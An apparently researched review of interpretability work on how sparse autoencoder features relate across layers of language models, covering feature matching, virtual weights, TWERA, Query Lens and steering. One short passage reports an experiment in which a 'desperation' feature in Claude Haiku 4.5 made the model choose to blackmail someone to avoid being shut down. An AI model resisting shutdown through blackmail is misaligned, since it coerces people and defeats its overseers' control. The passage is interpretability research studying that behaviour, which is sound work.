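Differences in scale complicate the comparison. Each Gemma Scope feature activates only when its input exceeds its own learned threshold. Activation vectors grow longer with depth, and the thresholds grow with them. Balagansky and colleagues therefore multiplied each decoder vector by its feature's threshold and divided the encoder vector by it. A feature with a threshold of 3 then has a decoder vector of length 3 and a threshold of 1, while the SAE's output stays the same. A language model that compared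 the features' labels judged the resulting pairs to be better.

Matching on decoder vectors alone worked about as well as matching on encoders and decoders together, but matching on encoder vectors alone worked poorly. The researchers also followed features from layers 10, 12 and 20 and found that they stayed similar to their matches in later layers for about five layers, with the similarity declining gradually. Before layer 10, almost no matched pairs had the same meaning. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences in sparsity between the SAEs of neighbouring early layers, so the mismatch may not reflect the model itself.

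A one-to-one pairing also handles specialisation poorly. If a feature for green at one layer becomes separate features for green in prose and green in code at the next, only one of the two can be paired with it, and the other gets an unrelated partner. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs each downstream feature with the upstream feature whose decoder vector is most similar, so several specific features can share a general one. Between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, this simpler rule predicted the next layer's activations better than the one-to-one pairing did.

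Both results may depend on Google's use of the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, learned of the shared seed from the developers and think SAE Match's positive results likely depend on it. They also trained pairs of SAEs on the same data with different seeds. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart by encoder and by decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Only 42% of features were shared for an SAE with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, and 30% for one with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

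One of the features without a counterpart responded to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text, similar to the features for "the" in a particular context. A language model could predict its activity well from its label, but the closest feature in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A specific feature that seems to first appear at some layer could therefore have existed earlier in the model but been missing from the earlier layer's dictionary. The overlap between seeds also decreased as dictionaries grew, so the large dictionaries, which contain the most specific features, are among the least repeatable.

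One can train the dictionaries of different layers to correspond instead of matching them afterwards. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) does this with a separate transcoder for each layer. The transcoder converts the layer's activation vector into 32 active features, and its decoder uses them to predict the next layer's vector. The next layer's encoder then converts this prediction into features, which should match the features it computes from the real vector. Training runs backwards from the last layer, where the target is the model's own output.

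The researchers measured the connections between adjacent layers with virtual weights and calculated how much of each feature's total absolute weight went to its five strongest successors. In GPT-2 Large, the share was 54.5% for their method, 37.4% for crosscoders and 23.1% for ordinary SAEs. The training objective favours concentrated connections, so the figure is not very informative by itself. An unconstrained map between the two sets of features reached an even higher average over eight models (76.6% against 53.7%), but it predicted the next layer's feature scores no better than assuming that the activation vector had not changed.

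Feature labels provide more independent evidence. One language model described 50 features and their strongest successors, and another judged whether each pair of descriptions matched. It judged that 72% of the pairs shared a concept, compared with 48% for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output and 2% for random pairs.

Kaneko and colleagues followed the strongest connection from layer to layer and found a feature for positive evaluations that persisted from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech split into one for what someone said, which received 22% of its weight, and one for who said it, which received 18%. This split resembles a general feature with two more specific successors, although the successors differ in content rather than in context. The researchers did not subtract the decoder vectors or trace which neurons caused the split.

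Some general and specific features may not form an upstream-downstream pair. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes the general green feature and the hex-code feature from the grass example. Both are in similar middle layers, so subtracting their decoder vectors would not identify anything that the model computed between them.

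### Allowing for drift between layers

Crosscoder experiments at Anthropic showed that a feature can change direction between layers without changing meaning. Suppose the general feature for green is still present in the later layer, but its direction there has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its earlier direction. Subtracting the earlier unit vector from the later one would leave a remainder of length about 0.6, even though the feature is just as general as before.

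The simplest correction is to find the general feature in the downstream dictionary too and subtract that version. If the dictionary has no such feature, one can estimate how the layers in between transform the activation vectors. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fitted a linear map for this purpose:

predicted x_later = T x_earlier + b

Both vectors belong to the same token. Applying T to the upstream general vector would estimate its downstream direction, but the researchers used T for a different test. For each downstream SAE feature with decoder vector d, they compared the actual value of d · x_later with the value predicted from the earlier layer. R² is the share of variation that the prediction explains. An R² close to 1 suggests that the model carried the feature forward linearly, while a low R² suggests that it computed the feature between the two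 layers.

They ran the test on Gemma 2 2B with layers 10 and 20 as targets. For layer 10, many features had an R² above 0.95 when the earlier layer was one or four layers away. Fewer features passed this threshold over longer distances, and fewer passed it at layer 20 than at layer 10, even over short distances. They also estimated how many of the stream's 2,304 dimensions the linear map could use effectively. For layer 10, the estimate was 2,198 over one layer and 1,291 over ten.

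Replacing the real activation vectors with predictions at 5 of 256 positions raised the loss by at most 7.1% as much as setting those vectors to zero, even when the predictions came from ten layers earlier. This is evidence that the map is accurate overall, but the predictions could miss a rare specific feature without much effect on the average loss.

For context-specific features, it is useful that the test measures the strength along the decoder vector before any SAE threshold. If the earlier vector already contains green and code and the model only carries them forward as a sum, a linear map can predict that strength, even if the SAE turns the sum into a "green in code" feature. If an MLP in between computes an interaction between green and code, the prediction should be worse. The test would be more sensitive if run on u instead of the whole decoder vector, because the general part may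 be easy to predict.

However, either an MLP's computation or information that attention copied from another token can produce a low R², because the map uses only the current position and context often comes from other tokens. T can also include part of what the layers add, since it is fitted to ordinary text. If green often occurs in code, the estimate of the general direction will contain some of the specific direction. Fitting T on text without code would reduce this problem.

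### Finding what wrote the remainder

Laptev and colleagues used decoder similarity to infer where features come from within a layer. They took a feature from the residual stream after the layer and compared its decoder vector with every feature in three other dictionaries, trained on the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. The highest cosine similarity in each gives three scores, which they interpret as follows:

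| Similarity to the earlier stream | Similarity to the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The layer passed the feature on |
| High | High | Attention or the MLP changed an existing feature |
| Low | High | Attention or the MLP created the feature |
| Low | Low | Similarity does not explain the feature |

The thresholds for "high" and "low" differ from layer to layer. The researchers checked the rule on general web text, children's stories, mathematical text and Python code, and recorded which of a feature's three closest matches were active on the same token. The similarity scores differed between the resulting groups as expected.

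The mix of feature origins changed with depth. In layers 0 to 5 of Gemma 2 2B, most features either came from the earlier stream or had no active match. The mix was fairly stable from layer 6 to 15. After that, the share from the earlier stream rose, while the share from the MLP alone peaked around layer 18 and then fell. The researchers conclude that the last layers create fewer new features. Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, showed a similar pattern.

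Other parts of the result depend more on the dictionaries. In Gemma, features with no active match were the largest group, and attention was rarely an origin. Attention was a common origin in Llama Scope, and Laptev and colleagues suspect a problem with the attention SAEs they trained for Gemma. The same feature could also have different origins on different tokens. This is plausible for a general feature that attention brings in on one token and the MLP computes on another, but it means a single comparison of weights cannot determine a feature's origin.

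Their most detailed example comes close to showing a general feature becoming more specific. They started from a layer-24 feature for the Standard Model of particle physics and traced its closest matches back through earlier layers. The match at layer 16 responded to measurements in particle physics experiments, while the one at layer 17 responded to gauge bosons, the particles that carry forces. The layer-17 decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to the layer-16 feature and 0.79 to an MLP feature for gauge theories. The researchers suggest that the MLP added theoretical content to an existing feature.

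The researchers did not perform the subtraction, but their published scores imply that removing the layer-16 direction from the layer-17 vector would leave a vector of length √(1 − 0.48²) ≈ 0.88. If the MLP feature were perpendicular to the layer-16 feature, the two would account for 0.48² + 0.79², or about 85%, of the squared length of the layer-17 vector. Any overlap between the two features would change this figure, and the researchers do not report how much they overlap.

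A similar change at layer 7 is harder to interpret. The feature there had a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature for datasets and classification, but only 0.30 to its match in layer 6. Laptev and colleagues consider it a modified version of the earlier feature, though by their table of cases one could also call it new.

These comparisons stop at the MLP's dictionary features. To find individual neurons and heads, one can use the fact that the residual stream is a sum:

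u · x_later = u · x_earlier + Σ (u · head output) + Σ a (u · o)

The sums are over all attention heads and neurons between the two layers, where a is a neuron's activation and o is its output weights. Each term is how much one component adds along u on a particular token.

One would compare how much each head and neuron adds along u for green in code, green in prose, red in code and red in prose. A head that adds along u for both colours in code is probably just copying the context. A neuron that adds along u only for green in code is a much better candidate for the source of a combination.

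Comparing weights alone would produce false matches. In a stream with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 or −0.02, but the best match among 50,000 random directions would reach about 0.09. A single neuron sometimes writes nearly all of a feature. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined an SAE with 262,144 features on an MLP's output in Gemma 3 4B. Only 4.4% of the features had both an encoder and a decoder vector close to the output weights of one neuron, although they accounted for 19% of feature activity. With a different random seed, 83% of these features reappeared, compared with 1.2% of the others. A remainder vector that matches one neuron is therefore more trustworthy than one that exists only in a dictionary, but most features probably won't match a single neuron.

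### Testing the result by ablation

To test a candidate neuron, one should remove only the part of its output that lies along u:

new o = o − (o · u) u

The neuron can then still write along the general direction. If the neuron helps form the specific feature, the change should mainly affect green in code. Removing an equally large part along a random direction would serve as a control.

Laptev and colleagues tested their pairs more broadly by running Gemma on 35 web texts, selecting 13,106 active features at layers 6, 12 and 18, and removing the contributions of each feature's closest matches. Removing the closest match switched off the downstream feature more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. When a feature had several active matches, the researchers usually had to remove all of them to switch it off.

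This confirms that the matches are related, but part of the effect follows from geometry. If two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, removing 10 units along one also removes 8 units along the other. So the specific feature may switch off even if the model never used the general one to compute it. Removing the general feature's direction only after the layer that supposedly computed the specific one would help separate these explanations.

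The researchers also tried to steer the model's output. To suppress scientific concepts, they chose ten features, including ones for gravity, dark matter and quantum theory. They traced each through the layers, kept the matches with a relevant meaning and reduced their activations. They prompted the model with the start of a sentence about the biggest problem in contemporary theoretical physics, and a language model scored the continuations for topic and coherence. Reducing features across several layers worked better than reducing only the original ten and was less sensitive to the strength of the intervention.

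In a smaller experiment, they promoted the theme of research methodology. Changing matched features at layer 5 worked best, although none of their starting features was in that layer. Promoting a theme across several layers generally strengthened it but could make the text less coherent.

A layer-12 feature for London is another example. Earlier researchers had noticed that strongly increasing it could make Gemma write about fashion and exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues found that its matches in the first half of the network were related to fashion, so the London feature may retain part of an earlier meaning. These experiments show that the matches are useful for steering, but not that an earlier feature becomes a later one, because any group of features about the same topic could have a similar effect.

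### Why absorption can produce the same picture

The dictionary can also produce a cosine similarity of 0.8 through absorption, where a specific feature's decoder vector includes the general feature's direction. Suppose the model represents green in code as d_general + 0.75u. One dictionary could use two active features, with decoder vectors d_general and u. Another could use a single feature in the direction of the sum. The sum has length 1.25, so the feature's unit decoder vector is 0.8 d_general + 0.6u, the specific vector from the worked example.

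Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation vector exactly, but the "green in code" feature has a cosine similarity of 0 to the general one in the first dictionary and 0.8 in the second. The similarity therefore depends on how the dictionary divides up the vector, even when the model's activations are identical. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary. If u is the direction for code, the model has only added two general features, yet the dictionary contains the same specific vector.

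Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analysed the same kind of representation for families such as fruit, with apple and banana as its members. They compared a dictionary with one feature per member to a dictionary with only the shared family direction. With k members active at once and a remainder of length α beside a family vector of length 1, the family-only dictionary has the lower cost if the penalty per active feature is at least

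α² k / (k − 1)

At α = 0.75, the threshold is about 1.13 for two active members and 0.75 for four. With only one member active, which is the relevant case for colours in code, no finite penalty is high enough, because both dictionaries use one feature but only the member's own feature also reconstructs the remainder.

The study also illustrates why steering with the whole specific vector is uninformative. Adding family directions to the residual stream of Pythia-160M made the model more likely to produce the family's name, and adding member directions had the same median effect. Because a member's vector contains the family direction, one would expect the same effect whether or not the model uses the rest of the vector.

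If the general feature in the downstream dictionary does not activate on green in code, that is a sign of absorption. Researchers can also avoid the problem by separating the shared and specific parts without a dictionary. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) presents a method that uses labelled activations to learn one shared direction for a concept, plus a perpendicular direction for each environment where the concept occurs. The algebra is the same as in the subtraction, but the method has no sparsity penalty that could merge the two parts. The result can still be a plain sum, because the direction for the code environment might be the same for every colour.

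### Is the added direction the same in every case?

In a 2024 list of project ideas, Apollo Research proposes a test that bears on this last possibility. A feature for mathematics and a feature for physics might both split, so that each has a version for topology. The test is whether the direction that turns mathematics into topology in mathematics is the same as the one that turns physics into topology in physics. Apollo Research also asks the same question about high-dimensional spaces, and asks why the original SAEs did or did not find such directions as separate features.

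For colours, the equivalent is to compare the step from green to green in code with the step from red to red in code. If the model simply adds a vector for code, both remainders should point in the same direction. If each pair has a direction of its own, they should differ. When both occur, the cosine similarity indicates the proportions. Suppose that

u_green = 0.8 s + 0.6 p_green

u_red = 0.8 s + 0.6 p_red

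where s is the shared direction and all three vectors on the right have length 1 and are perpendicular. The cosine similarity between the remainders is then 0.8² = 0.64. This is also the share of each remainder's squared length that belongs to the common direction.

The comparison should use perpendicular remainders, which are left after subtracting a specific feature's projection onto the general feature, rather than plain differences between decoder vectors. For example, if mathematics, physics and topology have perpendicular directions, an equal mixture for topology in mathematics has the decoder vector (0.71, 0, 0.71), and one for topology in physics has (0, 0.71, 0.71). Subtracting the general vectors for mathematics, (1, 0, 0), and physics, (0, 1, 0), leaves two vectors with a cosine similarity of only 0.85, even though the topology direction is identical, because SAEs shorten the mixtures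 to length 1. Subtracting the projections instead leaves (0, 0, 0.71) in both cases.

Nobody appears to have published this test for general and context-specific features in a language model. Leask and colleagues came close with their meta-SAE experiment, in which they looked for common parts in the decoder vectors of a large dictionary. But they did not report whether the same part accounts for the difference between the general and the specific feature in different pairs.

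*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) searched SAE features for a related pattern, parallelograms in which, for example, the same step leads from man to woman and from king to queen. These could become visible once the researchers had removed directions unrelated to meaning. Two remainders might therefore have low similarity because of irrelevant differences that need removing first.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applied a version of this test to activations instead of decoder vectors. It compared a model's activations on identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other describing the same speaker as cautious. In each of four unrelated domains, including code and sports, the differences gave a set of four directions. The overlap between sets from different domains averaged 0.51, where 1 means identical.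 The set shared across domains overlapped much less with the corresponding sets for writing style (0.18) and topic (0.10). The model thus seems to reuse much of its representation of a reckless speaker across domains, but a considerable part differs between them.

Such overlaps need a baseline. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that 88% of each direction for a type of medical error lies along a common direction for incorrect answers. When the researchers shuffled the error labels, the figure was still 63%. The difference was clear, but most of the overlap did not depend on distinguishing types of error. In the colour test, shuffling which specific feature is paired with which general one could provide a similar baseline.

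Even highly similar remainders may not be interchangeable. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that compare images with text and isolated the remainder that represents negation in phrases like "not a cat" and "not a dog". The remainders pointed in very consistent directions across concepts, but swapping them between concepts, such as using the one for dogs with cats, destroyed their alignment with what they were supposed to represent. A small part of each vector evidently carried information about the concept. For colours in code, it would be useful to test such a swap as well as measure cosine similarity.

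The general and specific vectors could also have a regular relationship even if the remainders are dissimilar. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) found that the direction for a digit in the answer to a sum often depends on context, such as the next higher digit. The researchers estimated a rotation that maps the directions for all the digits from one context to another, and used the rotated directions to edit the model's answers. If colours worked the same way, the step from "green" to "green in code" would differ from the step from "red" to "red in code", but a rotation estimated from several colours could still predict the step for a new one.

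## Comparing what general and specific features connect to

A remainder vector shows how a specific feature's decoder vector differs from a general one's, but not whether later layers use the difference. To find out, one can compare which downstream features the two features affect.

Researchers usually describe a dictionary feature by listing the texts on which it is most active and the tokens whose scores it raises most. They find these tokens by taking the dot product of the feature's decoder vector with each token's unembedding. This calculation, known as the logit lens, leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature. Two features can therefore have nearly identical lists and still affect the model's answers differently.

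### Virtual weights

One can start with the features' virtual weights, which are the dot products of their decoder vectors with the encoder vectors of downstream features. Suppose that green, hex notation and colour naming have perpendicular directions, which serve as coordinates. Two upstream features represent green in hex codes and green as a colour name, with decoder vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) respectively.

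| What reads the feature | Its vector | Hex feature | Naming feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output score for "green" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Downstream feature for the next hex digit | (0.5, 1, −0.5) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Downstream feature for saying "green" | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Both features directly raise the score for "green" by the same amount, so the logit lens does not distinguish them. Their virtual weights do. The green part that they share adds 0.4 to each connection in the last two rows, and the rest comes from the parts that differ. In general, the virtual weights from two features to the same target differ by

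(d₁ − d₂) · e

where d₁ and d₂ are the decoder vectors and e is the target's encoder vector. A difference in virtual weights therefore means that the target reads some of what distinguishes the two features.

The same arithmetic helps assess features that a dictionary may have created. If the decoder vector for "green in code" is only the sum of the directions for green and code, its virtual weight to any target is the sum of the weights from those two directions, up to a common scale factor. If the weights don't fit this sum, the decoder vector must contain another direction. An absorbed feature's decoder vector includes the general feature's direction, so the absorbed feature also inherits the general feature's connections.

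For a cross-layer transcoder feature, Ameisen and colleagues add up the decoder vectors that write to the residual stream before the downstream feature reads it, then take the dot product of that sum with the downstream feature's encoder vector.

### The fixed and variable parts of a connection

The virtual weight of a connection is fixed, but the upstream feature's activation varies from text to text. The virtual weight from the hex feature to the hex-digit feature is 1, so if the hex feature has an activation of 5 in a web page's style sheet, it adds 5 to the hex-digit feature's input. In a novel, the virtual weight is still 1, but the hex feature's activation is 0, so it adds nothing.

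SAE features on either side of an MLP have no such fixed connection. One affects the other through the MLP's neurons, and the effect depends on which neurons the rest of the text has activated. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an experiment on one text finds that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. We can't tell from this whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish surnames always would. With transcoders, the direct path from one feature to another runs only through the residual stream, where contributions add. But the connection describes the transcoder's approximation of the MLP, which may not match how the model produces the output.

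The method also works upstream. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding to find the tokens that would directly activate it most strongly. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". This let them guess, without running the model on any text, that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

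A context-specific feature often gets its context from another token, which adds a second variable factor. If an attention head copies an upstream feature to the current token, the contribution is

activation × attention weight × (e · Vd)

where d is the upstream decoder vector, e is the downstream encoder vector and V is the head's copying map. The last factor is fixed, but the attention weight changes from text to text. Features can also affect each other through intermediate features. A table of ordinary virtual weights omits both routes, so it could miss the connection that makes a feature specific to code.

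The additive inputs also limit what a feature can detect in one step. Suppose the colour and the context contribute separately to a downstream feature's input. The inputs for green in code and red in prose then have the same sum as the inputs for green in prose and red in code. If the feature is active for both of the first two combinations, it must also be active for at least one of the others. Ameisen and colleagues used this argument to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku needs intermediate features for addition. One of these features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

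### Interference between features

A serious drawback of virtual weights is that superposition also creates them between unrelated features. If unrelated vectors of length 1 point in random directions in a stream of 2,304 dimensions, a feature with ten million possible targets would have a virtual weight above 0.09 to roughly 80 of them by chance. A real connection with a weight of 0.09 would be hard to find among these, even if it were the feature's most important one.

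Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in an 18-layer model. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. They then examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together. These weights had no effect on those texts, although a larger sample might contain a few cases where they matter.

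In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the problem in small networks where they knew which connections the task required. One network had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. When they trained it twice from different starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the unwanted ones were unrelated between runs. In a harder task, where each output depended on several inputs, the useful and unwanted weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

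Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give a more direct example from a trained language model in *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text. An imperfect dictionary cannot be the cause, because this weight connects a token directly to an output score.

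Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it would raise the loss. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was slightly harmful. It was also about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model overrode its effect. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38.

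One of their examples is a context-specific feature that is active on line breaks in blocks of declarations in computer code, and only weakly active on some other whitespace. Its largest positive virtual weights come from token positions, but a second path through attention largely cancels those inputs. The most effective weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention brings evidence of code to both line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights mean that other whitespace needs more of this evidence to activate the feature. Someone who looked only at the largest positive weights would overestimate the role of position and miss how the model combines the token with its context.

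Raw virtual weights can still be informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promoted Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and most of these were helpful.

### Weighting by co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues tried two ways of reducing interference. One was to study only features active in a narrow domain. They selected the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. A similar study of colours could include only features active on colour words and colour codes.

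The other method is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which uses activations from a large collection of texts to adjust each virtual weight. If aᵢ is the activation of the upstream feature, aⱼ that of the downstream feature, and Vᵢⱼ their virtual weight, then

TWERAᵢⱼ = (average of aᵢaⱼ / average of aⱼ) × Vᵢⱼ

The averages cover all tokens. The fraction is the upstream feature's average activation on the tokens where the downstream feature is active, with more weight on tokens where that feature is stronger. If the two features are never active together, the fraction is zero and the connection disappears.

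For example, suppose a feature for green has an activation of 2 whenever it is active, and each of three downstream features has an activation of 1.

| Downstream feature | Virtual weight | Active tokens | Of these, tokens with green active | Fraction | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval law | 0.50 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hex digits | 0.30 | 20 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Lists of colours | 0.15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.30 |

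The adjustment removes the accidental connection to medieval law. It also moves lists of colours above hex digits, even though the weight to hex digits is twice as large.

When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the games feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top-ranked ones made sense. These still included its connections to another feature for naming games and to one for ultimate frisbee. But many connections with extremely small virtual weights also scored high, so TWERA relies heavily on which features occur together and does more than remove interference.

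*Circuit Insights* (2025) criticises TWERA because its values depend on the texts used to measure co-activation as well as on the weights. Suppose a feature for green in hex codes has a small connection to a general feature for saying "green". In a collection with little computer code, the hex feature would seldom be active when the general feature is, so the connection would get a lower score even though the weights are the same.

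TWERA also handles inhibition badly. A feature for green outside code could arise from a positive weight from green and a strong negative weight from code. If the code feature always suppresses the downstream feature, the two are never active together, so TWERA assigns a value of zero to the connection that makes the downstream feature context-specific. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem for some weights by calculating what would happen without the weight, including whether an inactive feature would become active.

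### Two features for green

Goel and colleagues used TWERA to compare features that look alike under the usual descriptions. For example, the prompt "What is the color of grass?", with instructions to answer in one word, activated two cross-layer transcoder features for green on the same token. The two features were most active on similar texts, mainly computer code that mentions green, and the tokens they promoted most were all related to green.

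One of the two features had its strongest downstream connections to features that predict the next digits of a hex code or recognise code that sets a colour, such as "success: #6dbe5b". The other connected most strongly to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model say "green".

The researchers then inhibited each feature by multiplying its activation by a negative number. Inhibiting the naming feature changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the hex feature left the answer unchanged. For the question "What is the hex value of green?", inhibiting the hex feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The hex feature therefore affects the model's behaviour only where the answer requires hex notation. Inhibiting the naming feature on the hex question would show whether the model also needs the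 more general feature to produce the code.

These interventions are stronger evidence than the lists of connections. A feature active mainly near hex codes would get high TWERA scores for hex-related targets partly because it is active alongside them, even if its decoder vector were almost the same as the naming feature's. Comparing the raw virtual weights from both features to the same targets would show whether their connections differ apart from this co-activation.

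A question about the colour of a sapphire gave a similar result with three features. One was for naming the colour blue, another was for the red, green and blue values computers use to specify colours, and the third was for colour in general. Only the feature for naming blue changed the answer when inhibited, from "blue" to "red". The more general feature therefore does not always determine the answer.

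To test the method more systematically, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely inhibiting each one was to change the answer, and varied the information it received. They repeated each ranking with the features in different orders, so that the correct feature appeared in every position twice.

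They scored the rankings with

normalised rank = (rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Most activating texts | 0.457 |
| Most activating texts and top output tokens | 0.446 |
| Most activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

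Ranking based on the activating texts alone was only slightly better than guessing, and adding the output tokens helped little. Downstream features helped more, but the ranking was still far from reliable.

The improvement is also uncertain because there were only ten groups. If the correct feature moved up one place in three groups of five features, the average would fall by 0.075, about the difference between 0.457 and 0.381. The researchers also chose groups in which exactly one feature had an effect. In other cases, several features might share the effect, or none might have one. Anthropic asks readers to treat the post like preliminary results a colleague presents at a lab meeting.

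Goel and colleagues applied the same method to several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model choose blackmail when strengthened.

### Effects that pass through later layers

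TWERA ranks a feature's immediate connections. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the feature's effect on the final output through all later layers, and traces the inputs that activate it back through all earlier layers. It uses the feature's encoder vector to list input tokens and its decoder vector to list output tokens.

The method approximates each attention layer and each MLP by a matrix J. If the stream changes by a small vector v, the component's output changes by about Jv. Because the component adds its output to the stream, the total change is v + Jv, or (I + J)v, where I leaves the vector unchanged. After two components, the change is

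(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

The first term is the direct effect, which the logit lens measures. The next two are each component's response to the feature, and the last is the second component's response to the first one's response. Query Lens starts with the decoder vector, includes all such terms up to the last layer, and takes the dot product with each token's unembedding. For the input list, it works backwards from the encoder vector to find the tokens that would increase the feature's activation most if they replaced the current one.

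The logit lens associated one early feature in GPT-2 Small with fragments such as "resil" and "stru". Query Lens associated it with "forestry", "deforestation", "WWF" and "zoo".

Lee and colleagues tested the 25-token lists on SAE features from four models. For the input score, they took the token that most activated a feature in each of at least 20 texts and calculated what share of these tokens appears in the input list. For the output score, they strengthened the feature after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and calculated what share of the 25 most promoted tokens appears in the output list.

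| Model | Input score, logit lens | Input score, Query Lens | Output score, logit lens | Output score, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The input lists improved a great deal, but the output lists improved only modestly. Even with Query Lens, most of the tokens a feature promotes are missing from its output list.

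The benefit also depends on depth. In a test on Gemma 3 1B with a smaller dictionary, the output score rose from 1.0% to 4.6% at layer 7 but fell from 18.3% to 15.6% at layer 22, near the output. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the matrices J depending on the text, so that the longer paths add variation as well as information.

For an average feature at layer 7, 89% of the squared size of the estimated effect varied from token to token, and the other 11% was common to all tokens. Some of this variation may be irrelevant to the output, but it suggests that one feature can have different effects in different contexts. A general feature for green could therefore help produce a hex code in one text and a colour name in another, without a separate feature for each.

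*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes intervening on the same feature in many contexts and measuring how similar the downstream effects are. The effects might be nearly the same in every context, vary in a few regular ways, or have no simple pattern. For the general green feature, a regular difference between code and prose would be evidence that later layers make its effect context-specific.

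### Does each layer read its own part of a feature?

Lee and colleagues also suggest why one decoder vector can affect later layers differently. According to their Subspace Channel Hypothesis, each later layer responds mainly to the part of the vector that lies in a small set of directions, and these directions differ between layers.

They tested the idea on GPT-2 Small with 1,000 SAE features from each source layer. For each of the 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, they calculated the later layer's response Jv to every feature, then fitted a simpler formula:

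response ≈ BAv

Here A reduces the 768-dimensional vector v to 64 numbers, and B converts them into a response. On features outside the training set, the formula explained 57% of the squared size of the responses.

They then compared the 64-dimensional spaces spanned by the columns of BA, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical spaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average overlap was 0.567 when two formulas had the same later layer and 0.151 when they had different ones. The expected overlap for random spaces of this size is 64/768, or about 0.083. The overlap also declined as the later layers got further apart.

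This is clear evidence that each layer has its own characteristic responses, but it does not quite test the hypothesis. Comparing the rows of A would be a more direct test, because they determine which part of the feature the layer reads, whereas the columns of BA span the directions in which it can write its response. If the rows differ between layers, one layer could respond to the part of a vector that is specific to green in code, while another responds only to the part that the vector shares with green in general.

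## Where in the network specific features are formed

A model could form a feature such as "green in code" in an early layer and carry it through the network, or assemble it just before predicting the next token. Earlier results differ on this. In Houghton and colleagues' tests, the interaction between a word and its grammatical class was largest near the output, whereas Laptev and colleagues concluded that the last layers of Gemma 2 create few new features. Other researchers have looked for specialised layers, neurons and weights, and much of their disagreement comes from measuring different things.

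### Token features and attention features

To find out what SAE features do at different depths, Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature's vectors with the model's own weights. They made four calculations, none of which requires any text:

| Feature's vector | Model's weights | What the calculation estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Token embeddings | Which input tokens activate the feature |
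| Decoder | Token unembeddings | Which output tokens the feature promotes |
| Decoder | Query matrices of the next attention layer | What a token with this feature attends to |
| Decoder | Key matrices of the next attention layer | How much attention a token with this feature attracts |

The query and key matrices produce the two vectors whose dot product determines how strongly one token attends to another.

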